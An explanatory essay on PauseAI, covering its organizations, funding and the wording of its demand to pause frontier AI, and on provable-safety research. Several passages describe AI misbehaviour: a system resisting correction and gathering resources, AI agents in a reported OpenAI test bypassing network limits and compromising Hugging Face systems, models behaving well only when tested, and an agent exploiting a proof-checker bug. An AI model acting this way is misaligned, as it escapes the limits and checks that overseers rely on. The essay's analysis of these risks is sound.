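# PauseAI's condition for ending an AI pause, and its members' disagreement over whether the pause should ever end

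## What PauseAI is and what it campaigns for

PauseAI is an international protest and lobbying movement that wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful general-purpose AI systems. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. The halt would have no set end date and would last until people know how to build such systems safely and can keep them under democratic control, meaning public authority over whether and how anyone builds and uses them. Two legally separate organizations use the name. PauseAI Global is a Dutch foundation that coordinates most of the national groups and usually calls itself simply PauseAI. PauseAI US is an American nonprofit with its own founder, staff and money.

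### The systems PauseAI wants to stop

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT. The demand covers these systems but not narrow AI, which does one kind of task, such as reading medical scans. According to PauseAI's *FAQ*, almost all existing AI and most future models would stay legal under the proposal. The FAQ still uses GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, as its example of a current model. Companies have since trained far stronger models, so it is now less clear how much "existing" AI this reassurance covers.

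Several frontier AI companies aim to build more capable systems than they have now. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is a system that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks, presumably including designing better AI. Alignment is the problem of making any such system reliably pursue the aims its makers or users intend. This is hard partly because engineers build a frontier model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing out its behaviour line by line. Good scores in training do not prove that the model will behave the same way in new situations.

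The fear of losing control begins with a system that pursues an aim slightly different from the intended one. Almost any aim is easier to reach with more money, computing power and access, and harder to reach once somebody switches the system off. A system that plans well would therefore tend to gather resources and resist correction, whatever its aim. People can notice and fix the fault in a weak system, but if the system plans better than they do, they may notice too late or be unable to act. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quotes Chris, a 33-year-old protester, who said such a system could extinguish human life in its quest for more power, while doing what it thinks its programming requires.

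Researchers disagree about how likely this is, and the estimates that PauseAI cites in its FAQ vary widely. Among AI safety researchers they range from 2% to 97%, with an average of 30%. Among AI researchers overall, the mean is about 14% and the median 5%. PauseAI concedes that both groups may be skewed, since people who expect disaster are more likely to go into safety work and people who expect benefits are more likely to go into AI. Its argument does not depend on a high estimate, though. PauseAI asks whether anyone would board a test flight whose engineers gave it a 14% chance of crashing. The comparison leaves out what people would lose by staying on the ground, which is little for a passenger but might be a good deal for a world without more advanced AI.

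In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI found out afterwards. The incident caused nothing close to extinction, but it gave campaigners a more concrete example of AI getting around the limits its developers set.

### From an open letter to a movement

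The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called for a pause before PauseAI did. In March 2023, about a week after the release of GPT-4, it published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, but the laboratories continued training.

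Meindertsma started PauseAI about two months later. He ran a software firm, Ontola.io, and had earlier co-founded Argu, an open-source platform for involving citizens in decision-making, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, he put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the risk. The group's first public action was a protest by a handful of people outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

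The letter addressed laboratories, whereas PauseAI asks governments for an international treaty, reasoning that a company or country that stopped alone would fall behind the others. The letter also asked for a pause of at least six months, whereas PauseAI sets a condition for ending it. The letter fixed no end date either, but a laboratory that had stopped training for six months could fairly have claimed to have done what the signatories asked. Under PauseAI's demand, the pause would last until the condition was met. The two campaigns were never rivals, and PauseAI announced in 2025 that the Future of Life Institute had become one of its funders that year.

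The protests grew slowly at first. Supporters stood outside the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and in May 2024 they held coordinated protests in thirteen countries ahead of the summit in Seoul. A demonstration in London in the summer of 2025 attracted a few dozen people. In February 2026 about 300 marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. PauseAI organized that march with Pull the Plug, a newer British group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. In November 2026 PauseAI's British chapter again drew hundreds of people to a protest in London.

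### PauseAI Global

PauseAI Global's legal entity is Stichting PauseAI, a foundation with an address in Utrecht. PauseAI's *Legal information* gives its goal as to "mitigate the most catastrophic risks of AI" and does not mention a pause. Meindertsma now chairs the board. The chief executive is Maxime Fournes, a former machine-learning engineer who joined in November 2023 and led the French chapter until his promotion. PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* announced the change at the end of 2025, and he still held the post in October 2026. Descriptions from before the change, such as Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, name Meindertsma as the leader.

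The fullest recent account of PauseAI is *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a mid-2026 appeal to donors by da Rui and Fournes. They describe a federation whose national chapters run their own campaigns and adopt a common charter, mission statement, set of public positions and code of conduct, which they may add to but not contradict. PauseAI Global owns the brand and can withdraw a chapter's licence to use it. The official position is therefore fairly uniform across countries, but it doesn't show what individual volunteers expect to happen once a pause is in force.

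PauseAI's size is hard to state in one number because the published figures count different things. The group gave its membership as over 600 in 2025. A year later da Rui and Fournes wrote of thousands of supporters and volunteers, more than fifteen national groups and around 200 applications to volunteer each month; the French chapter alone had over a hundred paying members. By October 2026 PauseAI had groups in 17 countries, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. Sign-ups had risen to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face incident, and reached 681 in the week when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The sign-up figures don't measure how many of these newcomers have stayed.

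Street protest is PauseAI's most visible work, but much of the rest is ordinary lobbying. Chapters use a tool called Activoice that lets supporters send a personalized email to a representative in under a minute. In February 2026, PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament that eight MEPs attended. The German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. About 60 British politicians signed the UK chapter's open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, over the company's safety commitments.

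All this has cost less than $600,000 since 2023, according to Da Rui and Fournes. In a comment under the essay, Fournes contrasted that with the $17 million that the Future of Life Institute spent in 2024 alone. Da Rui and Fournes also warned that the money would run out in October 2026, and said the executive team needed at least $300,000 a year to continue. It is unclear whether new funding has replaced what ran out. The November march in London is weak evidence either way, because the British chapter now has to raise its own money. Late that month, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) still described grassroots groups as very underfunded compared with the rest of the AI safety field.

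### PauseAI US

Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US and remains its executive director. She holds a Harvard doctorate in evolutionary biology, worked as an animal welfare activist, and led the first PauseAI protest in the United States in 2023. Shapira introduced her as executive director in *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, on his interview show *Doom Debates* in October 2026.

The organization has three employees, according to Alvaro Cuba, its development director, who joined the discussion under da Rui and Fournes's essay. It is a 501(c)(3), a US charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from tax. Elmore (2024), in *AMA PauseAI US needs money ask founder exec dir Holly Elmore*, told prospective donors that she had full funding only until the end of that year, after a large grant round had given her nothing. In the 2026 discussion, a staff member said the current priority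 was getting volunteers across the country to meet congressional offices in their home districts. The organization also supports local volunteer groups and does media work.

Outsiders easily confuse the two organizations, and PauseAI Global's website added to the confusion by still listing Elmore among the heads of its national chapters in early 2026. By the middle of the year, da Rui and Fournes were stating at the top of their appeal that PauseAI US was a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach. The two organizations also broke openly in 2026. Several commenters were unconvinced by the disclaimer. One objected that it left out how closely the two had worked together at the start, and another predicted that the public would keep crediting or blaming each for what the other did. Both points seem fair. They also mean that a statement from "PauseAI" is weak evidence until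 one knows which organization made it, and that Elmore's remarks cannot be taken as the views of a volunteer in Paris or Berlin.

### A dated pause, an indefinite pause and a permanent ban

People who want to stop AI development use the words "pause", "moratorium" and "ban" loosely, so their proposals are best distinguished by what would end the halt. Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026) reported that Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate, came out for a pause in September 2026, the same month that Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar introduced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders himself had urged a pause the month before. PauseAI's FAQ describes its proposal as a ban on more powerful general systems that would last until a condition is met.

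A pause with an end date expires on that date unless those who want it to continue win a new decision to extend it. An indefinite pause lasts until a condition, here called the lifting condition, is met, which might take two years or two hundred. Those who want to end the pause must show that the condition has been met. A permanent ban has no lifting condition, because its supporters intend it to continue whatever anyone discovers about safety.

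PauseAI's published demand is an indefinite pause. The "immediate moratorium" that Chris wanted in London is also indefinite, since he would let the training of larger systems resume once people can do it safely. Stop AI, an American group that began in 2024, seeks a ban on developing AGI. According to PauseAI's account in Transformer, Stop AI's founders had wanted to carry out illegal direct actions and PauseAI's leaders would not allow it, so that split was over tactics rather than how long a halt should last.

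An indefinite pause and a permanent ban are less distinct than their definitions suggest. A later parliament can repeal a permanent ban, so "permanent" describes what its supporters intend, not a guaranteed outcome. An indefinite pause would have the same effect as a permanent ban if nobody could ever meet the condition for ending it. Two people can therefore make the same demand while one expects the halt to end within her lifetime and the other is sure it never will, and neither misstates the demand. This raises the questions of whether PauseAI is asking for a delay, after which companies may build superintelligence, or a settlement under which nobody builds it, and whether the people making the demand agree on the answer.

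## The wording of the condition and how it has changed

The wording of PauseAI Global's demand varies across its documents. Its proposal, which carries a version date, describes the treaty it wants. Its statement is a single sentence that anyone can sign. It also restates the demand in its FAQ and on pages that answer objections. (PauseAI US words its goal separately.) Most changes to the wording since 2023 look minor, but a few concern whether the pause could ever end.

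### From "more powerful than GPT-4" to "the most powerful"

The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" comes from *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). An obvious objection was that nobody knew what the phrase meant. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* answered that most researchers accept the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold.

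PauseAI's founder, Meindertsma, set the same threshold in an op-ed he wrote with Otto Barten before the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, PauseAI's first year. Barten directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs public debate about extinction risks. They wanted governments to prohibit training any model likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities, and they set two levels of conditions for going further. Regulators could approve a model once they were convinced that it risked neither a takeover nor an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems faster than people can follow. Going ahead with systems that did carry those risks would require a decisive solution to the technical alignment problem, as well as progress on combining humanity's different values, on limiting unforeseen side effects, and on "many more" issues that they didn't name. They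 didn't list democratic control as a condition, but they called democracy the best method so far for combining people's values, and they doubted that any organisation or political system could control a "godlike AI".

The GPT-4 wording was in PauseAI's proposal by 2 May 2024, the retrieval date given for the quotation in Wikipedia's *PauseAI*. PauseAI (2024) kept it in the version of 9 October, demanding in the heading a halt to training anything stronger than GPT-4 until "we know how to build them safely and keep them under ...".

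PauseAI (2025) rewrote the first half of that sentence in the version of 4 February, which a mirror of its website preserves. The demand became a "temporary pause" on "the most powerful general AI systems". The wording from "until" onward stayed the same. PauseAI gave no reason there for dropping GPT-4 from the heading. Presumably it did so because several companies were selling models stronger than GPT-4 by early 2025, and a ban on anything "more powerful" would have sounded like a ban on products already in use.

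PauseAI also changed its position on how a treaty should be agreed. In October 2024 it wanted every UN member state to sign. By February 2025 it had concluded that ordinary treaty-making was too slow and too easy to block, and asked for a new process that included the United States and China and that no single country could veto.

### What the thresholds cover

In the October 2024 version, PauseAI defined a model as "more powerful than GPT-4" if it met any one of three tests. The first was having more than 10¹² (a trillion) parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The second was using more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) in training, each of which is one addition or multiplication. The third was being expected to be more capable than GPT-4.

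The first two tests are connected by a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 arises because processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Training a model with 10¹¹ parameters, a tenth of the trillion-parameter size limit, on 1.7 × 10¹³ tokens would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 1.02 × 10²⁵, operations. That exceeds the compute limit, so the ban covers the model. A trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters on every token would cross the compute limit after only 1.7 trillion tokens. The size limit therefore matters mainly for sparse models, which use a fraction of their parameters on each token. If a trillion-parameter model used 50 billion at a time, training it on 1.7 × 10¹³ tokens would take about 5 × 10²⁴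 operations, which is under the compute limit.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice PauseAI's limit. The October 2024 rule's compute test therefore covered GPT-4, although its heading mentioned only systems more powerful than GPT-4. The rule applies to new training runs, so existing models could stay, but a company could not have trained an equivalent model without first guaranteeing safety. The mismatch probably comes from rounding to the nearest power of ten, and outside estimates of training compute are rough.

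In February 2025 PauseAI kept both numbers and replaced the third test with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. That is about the score OpenAI reported for GPT-4 in 2023, so GPT-4 was still the standard even though the heading no longer named it. The new heading suggests a limit that rises with the frontier, but the tests below it are fixed, and by 2026 models well short of the frontier could pass 86%. People who support the demand because they think it affects only "the most powerful" systems may not realize that the treaty text covers many others.

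PauseAI explained the capability test in *Pausing AI Development Might Go Wrong. How to Mitigate the Risks?*, a page about how a pause could fail. Better algorithms can make a smaller model dangerous, so a limit on size or compute alone would miss some dangerous models. PauseAI admitted that a cap on capabilities is hard to enforce, because developers can't reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

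Both dated versions also set a much lower threshold, above which training runs would need approval from an international agency. PauseAI gave one billion parameters as an example, and a model of that size runs on an ordinary laptop. It wanted the agency to approve deployments too. A developer of a fairly modest model would need permission, and a developer above the higher thresholds would need both permission and a guarantee of safety. This looks more like strict licensing than a pause that is either on or off. On its page about failures, PauseAI argued that approved runs would let researchers learn from bigger systems whose safety they could assure. The pause could therefore end one approved run at a time, without anyone declaring it over.

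Fixed thresholds are also easier to enforce for five years than for fifty. PauseAI's page on failures quotes Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who has argued against a pause, on the price of computing. If the performance of AI chips for a given price doubles every 2.5 years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, it rises 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. A university department might then be able to afford a training run that only a handful of companies can afford today. PauseAI accepts the problem. Its *Implementing a Pause internationally* states that the pause "may need to take many years" if provable safety turns out to be hard, that regulation would have to tighten over time, and that at some point hardware should stop improving. The proposal's section on long-term policy includes limits on chip design and on publishing more efficient training algorithms. So a permanent version of this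 pause would have to include permanent restrictions on what chipmakers may build and what computer scientists may publish, which the one-sentence statement doesn't mention.

### How "temporary" came and went

PauseAI added the word "temporary" to the heading between October 2024 and February 2025. It may have used the word earlier. A summary on an undated preview copy of its website calls for a "temporary pause" on systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which suggests that PauseAI added "temporary" before it removed the reference to GPT-4. The statement that supporters sign also included "temporary" until September 2025.

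That month PauseAI announced in its newsletter that it was removing the word "temporary" from its statement. Some readers had said the word sounded like a prediction that people would learn to build these systems safely quite soon, and PauseAI thought that reading was reasonable. It described the edit as a minor adjustment for clarity and wrote that its position "has not changed". It said that individuals might disagree about how hard alignment is, but that PauseAI had always held that nobody should race to build more powerful AI while the problem was unsolved. More than 700 people had already signed the statement, and PauseAI invited any who objected to the new wording to email to have their names removed.

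The claim that the position hadn't changed is mostly accurate. PauseAI had said in its proposal since at least October 2024 that the pause might have to last forever. Its founder, Meindertsma, said in an April 2024 interview, Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development*, that he was not convinced anyone could build a provably safe system, which suggests that PauseAI was not promising a short pause then either.

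For someone who had read only the statement, the edit was larger than PauseAI made it sound. A temporary measure is ordinarily one that will end, so a person who thinks superintelligence can never be safe would have had trouble signing the old sentence but can easily sign the new one. PauseAI explained the removal only by how long the pause might take, and did not mention that it might never end. It also left names in place unless signatories wrote in, so some of the 700 may be listed under a sentence they have never seen. Signatures from before September 2025 are therefore weaker evidence of support for a pause that might be permanent than for a temporary one.

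In a preview copy of its website from early 2026, PauseAI still summarised the proposal as a "temporary pause", possibly by oversight. But in their appeal to donors later that year, da Rui and Fournes wrote that humanity should not build superintelligent systems "until or unless" people know how to keep them safe and under control, which allows for the possibility that nobody ever finds out. They also described the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe rather than a goal in itself, which leaves room to keep it or give it up depending on what prevents catastrophe.

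### The two clauses that decide whether the pause can end

PauseAI wrote in both dated versions of the proposal that the alignment problem may turn out to be unsolvable, and that "in that case, we should never allow training of such systems".

Strictly speaking, this clause doesn't change the rule, since any indefinite pause lasts forever if nobody can meet its condition. But it shows that PauseAI has accepted that outcome in advance and has ruled out relenting just because the wait has gone on too long. Without the clause, a critic could say that the campaigners had overlooked an awkward consequence of their own wording, or that they would surely relent after thirty years without progress.

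The clause also covers more than superintelligence, which is what PauseAI fears. "Such systems" refers to everything above the proposal's thresholds, even though PauseAI's FAQ says that most of the next AI models probably won't threaten human existence. Taken literally, the clause would permanently ban training another GPT-4 if someone proved that nobody can align a superintelligence. PauseAI may not intend this. It might answer that nobody can tell in advance which model above the thresholds will be dangerous, which would be a reason to set them low, at least until someone can tell.

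The other clause is about power. Even if people can build controllable, safe AI, PauseAI wants them to "only build and deploy such technology with strong democratic control", because a superintelligence is too powerful for one company or country to control. Solving alignment is therefore not enough. Under the proposal, a company that proved its new system would do exactly what its owners wanted still could not go ahead, and stronger proof would make it matter more who the owners were.

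The pause would therefore end only if people both know how to build the systems safely and can keep them under democratic control. If either condition is impossible to meet, the pause is a permanent ban under its own terms, without any amendment to the treaty. Both conditions are also less likely to be met than either one alone. If each has an even chance of ever being met, and the two are independent, the pause has a one-in-four chance of ending. The conditions may well be connected, since a government that can inspect and correct an AI system could more easily control it democratically. But safe AI can also make the political condition harder to meet, by giving whoever owns it a reason not to share it.

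PauseAI has since made the political half more specific. In a version of the proposal that a third-party archive dates to 5 April, PauseAI (2026) would let a large enough coalition of the treaty's signatories veto the deployment of a superhuman AI system, even if the system was safe. They could object to details such as its instructions or the values its makers had instilled in it. Together with the February 2025 demand that no single country be able to block the treaty, this veto makes the pause easier to enter than to leave. That fits PauseAI's view of the stakes, because losing control of a superintelligence can't be undone, while a pause that lasts too long can still be lifted. The veto would also let a minority of governments prolong the pause for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a fear that a rival would benefit more.

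Another rule in the dated versions could prevent companies from deploying a superintelligence even if developers met both halves of the condition. PauseAI would allow companies to deploy a model only if it has no dangerous capabilities, and its page about failures lists manipulating people, planning strategically and writing code as examples. Any superintelligence could do all of these, however well aligned it was. PauseAI probably wrote the rule with weaker models in mind, for which the absence of a dangerous ability is the simplest evidence of safety. It can hardly have meant to exclude every superintelligence, since its 2026 veto over safe superhuman AI would then have nothing to apply to.

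### "Provably safe" and "know how to build them safely"

People often describe PauseAI's demand as a pause until AI is "provably safe". The phrase is PauseAI's own, but it appears in neither the signed statement nor the headings of the 2024 and 2025 proposals. It is prominent on PauseAI's page about how a pause could fail, in a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who fears that concern about AI could one day grow until all AI development becomes taboo and people lose its benefits for good. PauseAI says there that it could reduce this risk by stating clearly when development should resume, namely when it becomes possible to build provably safe AI. This is an odd way to reassure people that the pause would not last too long, because provable safety is the hardest standard to meet.

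A few paragraphs earlier on the same page, PauseAI gives a different test, saying that the pause should continue until there is a broad consensus that people know how to develop frontier AI safely, in both technical and democratic terms. In an older copy, PauseAI asked for a "good enough" consensus about how to align AI systems however powerful they were. The newer wording requires wider agreement about a smaller achievement, since building the current frontier safely takes less knowledge than aligning any possible system. Agreement also differs from proof, because governments might agree that a system was safe on the strength of good tests, or might keep arguing about a proof whose assumptions they distrusted.

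PauseAI's FAQ also calls for a ban on more powerful general AI systems until people know how to build "provably safe AI" and have it under democratic control. The phrase already appears in an older copy of the FAQ, from before PauseAI had received any significant funding, so it may not have started on the page about failures. In April 2024 Meindertsma told Clearer Thinking that PauseAI wanted a pause until companies could develop AI "provably safe", by which he meant a mathematical guarantee against very unsafe behaviour. Later in the conversation he said that resuming development should at least require some agreement that people could do it "safely enough". He also said he didn't know exactly how to define the conditions.

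"Know how to build them safely" is weaker in everyday English. Engineers know how to build safe bridges, although nobody has proved that a given bridge will never fall. They rely on tested materials, wide margins and a long record of bridges that stayed up. PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, which sets out how the group expects to succeed, also calls for a halt until "we know how to do it safely and under democratic control". A supporter could agree to that and expect something like the standards of civil aviation.

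PauseAI also says on that page that its proposal describes what it wants, but the proposal words the condition in two ways. Its heading refers to knowing how to build the systems safely, while the treaty measure under it would permit training only if developers can guarantee safety. A guarantee is much closer to proof than to a good record. People who call the condition reasonable and people who call it impossible can therefore both quote the proposal, but the treaty measure, which is the part governments would sign, better supports those who call it impossible.

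## What it would take to meet the condition

PauseAI's condition has a technical half, knowing how to build the systems safely, and a political half, keeping them under democratic control. A developer can tell from the thresholds on size and computation whether a training run needs a guarantee of safety, but PauseAI doesn't define "guaranteed" or name an acceptable level of risk. On democratic control, it says only that no single company or country may control a superintelligence. To judge whether both halves have been met, it names an international AI safety agency, which would approve training runs and deployments and hold periodic meetings on the progress of safety research. But it doesn't say who would run the agency, how the agency would vote, or who would declare the pause over.

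### Three standards of safety

One possible standard for safety is that a system passes its tests. Evaluations measure what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and in red-teaming people try to provoke it into doing harm. Some proposals for pausing rely mainly on such tests. Under the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, when a model fails a set of evaluations, its developer pauses some of its work, other developers pause related work, and they put safety precautions in place before resuming. PauseAI would also have its agency use evaluations and red-teaming, but it says that relying fully on evaluations is not enough.

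*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to doubt that testing alone can show an AI is safe. ChatGPT was evaluated in detail for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A model that can recognize a test might also behave well only during tests. Even without deception, testing gives weaker evidence than it seems to. The paper suggests that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its safety driver stepping in probably fails less than once in a million miles. This is a little generous, because a car that fails exactly that often has a 37% chance of passing this test. It would take about three million miles without an intervention to be 95% confident, and the result would apply only to roads and drivers like those in the test.

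A stronger standard is a numerical limit on the risk, backed by an argument that the true risk is lower. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory has since brought the rate below 0.4% a decade. With figures like these, regulators can set the highest acceptable frequency for accidents of each size. Engineers can also combine the figures for separate safeguards. Two safeguards that each fail once in a thousand times will fail together once in a million times if their failures are independent, but once in a thousand if the same weakness disables both. Most of the argument is therefore about whether the safeguards are independent. PauseAI's comparison with a test flight implies that a 14% chance of disaster is too high, but it doesn't establish what chance would be low enough.

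Formal proof is stronger still. The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that it offers the only guaranteed way to control an AGI. Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors, including Tegmark and Omohundro, then described a family of methods with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

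An airlock with two doors illustrates how the parts work together. In the world model, each door is either open or shut, and the control program moves one door at a time. The specification is that the two doors are never both open. To prove that the program meets it, an engineer shows that both doors start shut and that the program never opens one unless the other is shut. Since the airlock starts in a safe state and no single step can take it from a safe state to an unsafe one, it stays safe after any number of steps. This proof covers every sequence of commands the program could ever receive, while testing covers only the cases tried.

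Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, explain the difference by the logic of the two claims. "This program is safe" is a claim about every possible input, so a single input that makes the program act unsafely disproves it, while no finite number of safe results can prove it. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no general method can sort all programs into safe and unsafe. It may still be possible to prove that a particular program is safe, and Kang and Kim recommend designing a system from the start so that such a proof exists before anyone deploys it.

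A frontier model is harder to examine than the airlock program, so proponents mostly want to check what the model produces. The AI would propose an action or a piece of software, together with a proof that it meets the specification. A small, separate program would check the proof and block anything that failed. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is much easier, and even a superintelligence can't prove something false if the checker works. People could therefore use a system without trusting it. Tegmark and Omohundro would go as far as building chips that run only software with a valid proof. They expected neural networks to discover useful methods and AI to rewrite these as ordinary code that people and computers can reason about, so the software people deployed would generally not be a neural network.

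The checker works on the outputs of a system that already exists, but PauseAI's rule requires a guarantee before training. PauseAI wants to prevent companies from creating a dangerous system in the first place. A developer could perhaps prove something narrower in advance, such as that the computers used for training cannot send anything out. That would make the training run safe, but it would not show that the trained system was safe to use.

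### What the research has achieved

AI has become much better at finding proofs, as Tegmark and Omohundro predicted. Kang and Kim report that in October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with versions that a computer can check. Progress on the other two parts of Tegmark and Omohundro's prediction has been slower. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its priorities, but describes rigorous world models as still "challenging to construct".

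The most relevant practical effort is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple led at ARIA, a British government research agency. It originally set out to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. In November 2025 the programme dropped its plan to develop specialized AI for the task. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that Dalrymple expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into tools for modelling and proof. In May 2026 the programme's current director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the programme would concentrate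 on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. So people who might have supplied the proof PauseAI wants are no longer planning on it being required, though a treaty would presumably give them reason to start again.

The most convincing results so far are for conventional software. Ammann cites seL4, the core of an operating system. Researchers proved it correct, and it held up when skilled attackers tested it on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. Tegmark and Omohundro call the effort behind such proofs "gargantuan", and seL4 is tiny compared with a frontier model. AI may now greatly reduce the effort such proofs take.

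Several papers apply the idea to AI agents one action at a time. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) describes a scheme in which an agent attaches a short certificate to its action, and others can check the certificate without seeing all the private data behind it. This could suit an international agency whose members don't want to share secrets with each other. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes checking an agent's requests to use outside tools before the tools run. This needs no model of the agent's reasoning, but it assumes that the formal description covers every relevant change while the tool runs, including changes that others cause. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that no fixed set of formal rules can certify every safe action once actions become complex enough. The system would then have to supply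 a proof for each action, and the checker might block some harmless actions.

None of this is a proof that a frontier model is safe, and the programs that check proofs can themselves have faults. According to Kang and Kim, AI systems helped find several in Lean, which checks many of these mathematical proofs, and an OpenAI agent used one to "prove" a contradiction. Lean's developers have fixed these faults, but a superintelligence that found another could get a false proof accepted. A second, independent checker would reduce that danger.

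### A proof covers the model, and people live in the world

The airlock proof holds however long the program runs, but it doesn't stop a seal from cracking or a broken sensor from showing an open door as shut. This is the main objection to provable safety. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that bugs in the lander's software wouldn't make it fail, but they hadn't proved that it would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes only around 20% of the total risk to software.

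The problem gets worse as the harm gets harder to describe. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would hurt people means simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. A commenter on the post replied that proponents want something much easier to prove, which is that DNA-making machines cannot produce certain pathogens. That is a fair correction, but a guarantee based on a list of known pathogens would not cover a virus that nobody has thought of. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that proponents have only moved the problem into the world model. He would rather researchers worked directly on the specific threats that worry them. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) goes further and argues that even if somebody built a safe system, nobody could prove it was safe.

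The fullest reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, accepts that the guarantees are about a model. But the model doesn't have to be exact to be useful. It can state that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature, and a proof that works for every value below 50 still holds in the real world if the limit is right. A monitor can also watch the running system and switch to a simpler backup when the model's predictions fail. Dalrymple and colleagues add that people can allow for errors in the model. If it has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe within the model stays safe for n steps with a probability of at least

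(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the model used in a formal proof has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong each day, the proof guarantees only about a 69% chance of getting through a year safely. With a one-in-a-million chance each day, it guarantees about 99.96%. Even a formal proof therefore gives only a numerical limit on risk in the real world, and that limit is only as good as the estimate of ε, the daily chance that the model is wrong.

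Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that good world models are possible. This seems right, but the model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that people can't check. Cautious models work well when engineers can put tight limits on what might happen, as with a door or a firewall, but a general adviser talks to people, and almost any advice could lead some listener to do harm. The checker would have to block nearly everything if the model allowed for every possible reaction, and could no longer guarantee safety if the model allowed only for likely ones. Provable safety is therefore most plausible for systems with limited jobs, while PauseAI's condition is about the most general ones.

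PauseAI could avoid the problem by accepting a numerical limit, which Dalrymple and colleagues already count as a guarantee. It would then have to choose the number, which is partly a political decision.

### Which kind of democratic control

PauseAI's texts, like the 2023 open letter, are clearer about who should not decide than about who should. In that letter, the Future of Life Institute wrote that such decisions must not be left to "unelected tech leaders". Requiring approval by an international agency, consent from elected governments or direct consent from the public would take the decision away from technology executives, but each would give it to different people.

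PauseAI compares its proposed agency with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. PauseAI's agency would have more power, because it would approve each large training run and each deployment, whereas the IAEA leaves reactor licensing to national regulators. The new agency would not build AI, though. PauseAI distinguishes its proposal from plans to move all advanced development into one organization, which it fears would create a single point of failure. The agency could have expertise and independence from the companies, but ordinary people could influence its officials only indirectly, through their governments, each of which would be one member among many.

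"Democratic control" can't mean control by democratic governments alone if every UN member signs the treaty, as PauseAI wanted in October 2024. Many of those members' governments weren't freely elected, so voters can't remove them for making a bad decision about AI. A treaty limited to democracies would exclude China, whose involvement PauseAI calls crucial.

The public could also decide directly, through a referendum or a citizens' assembly. This would protect people from governments that agree to something most of their citizens oppose. But it could weaken the safety half of the condition. After a twenty-year pause, people with sick relatives might vote for a system that might find cures, even while most scientists still thought it dangerous.

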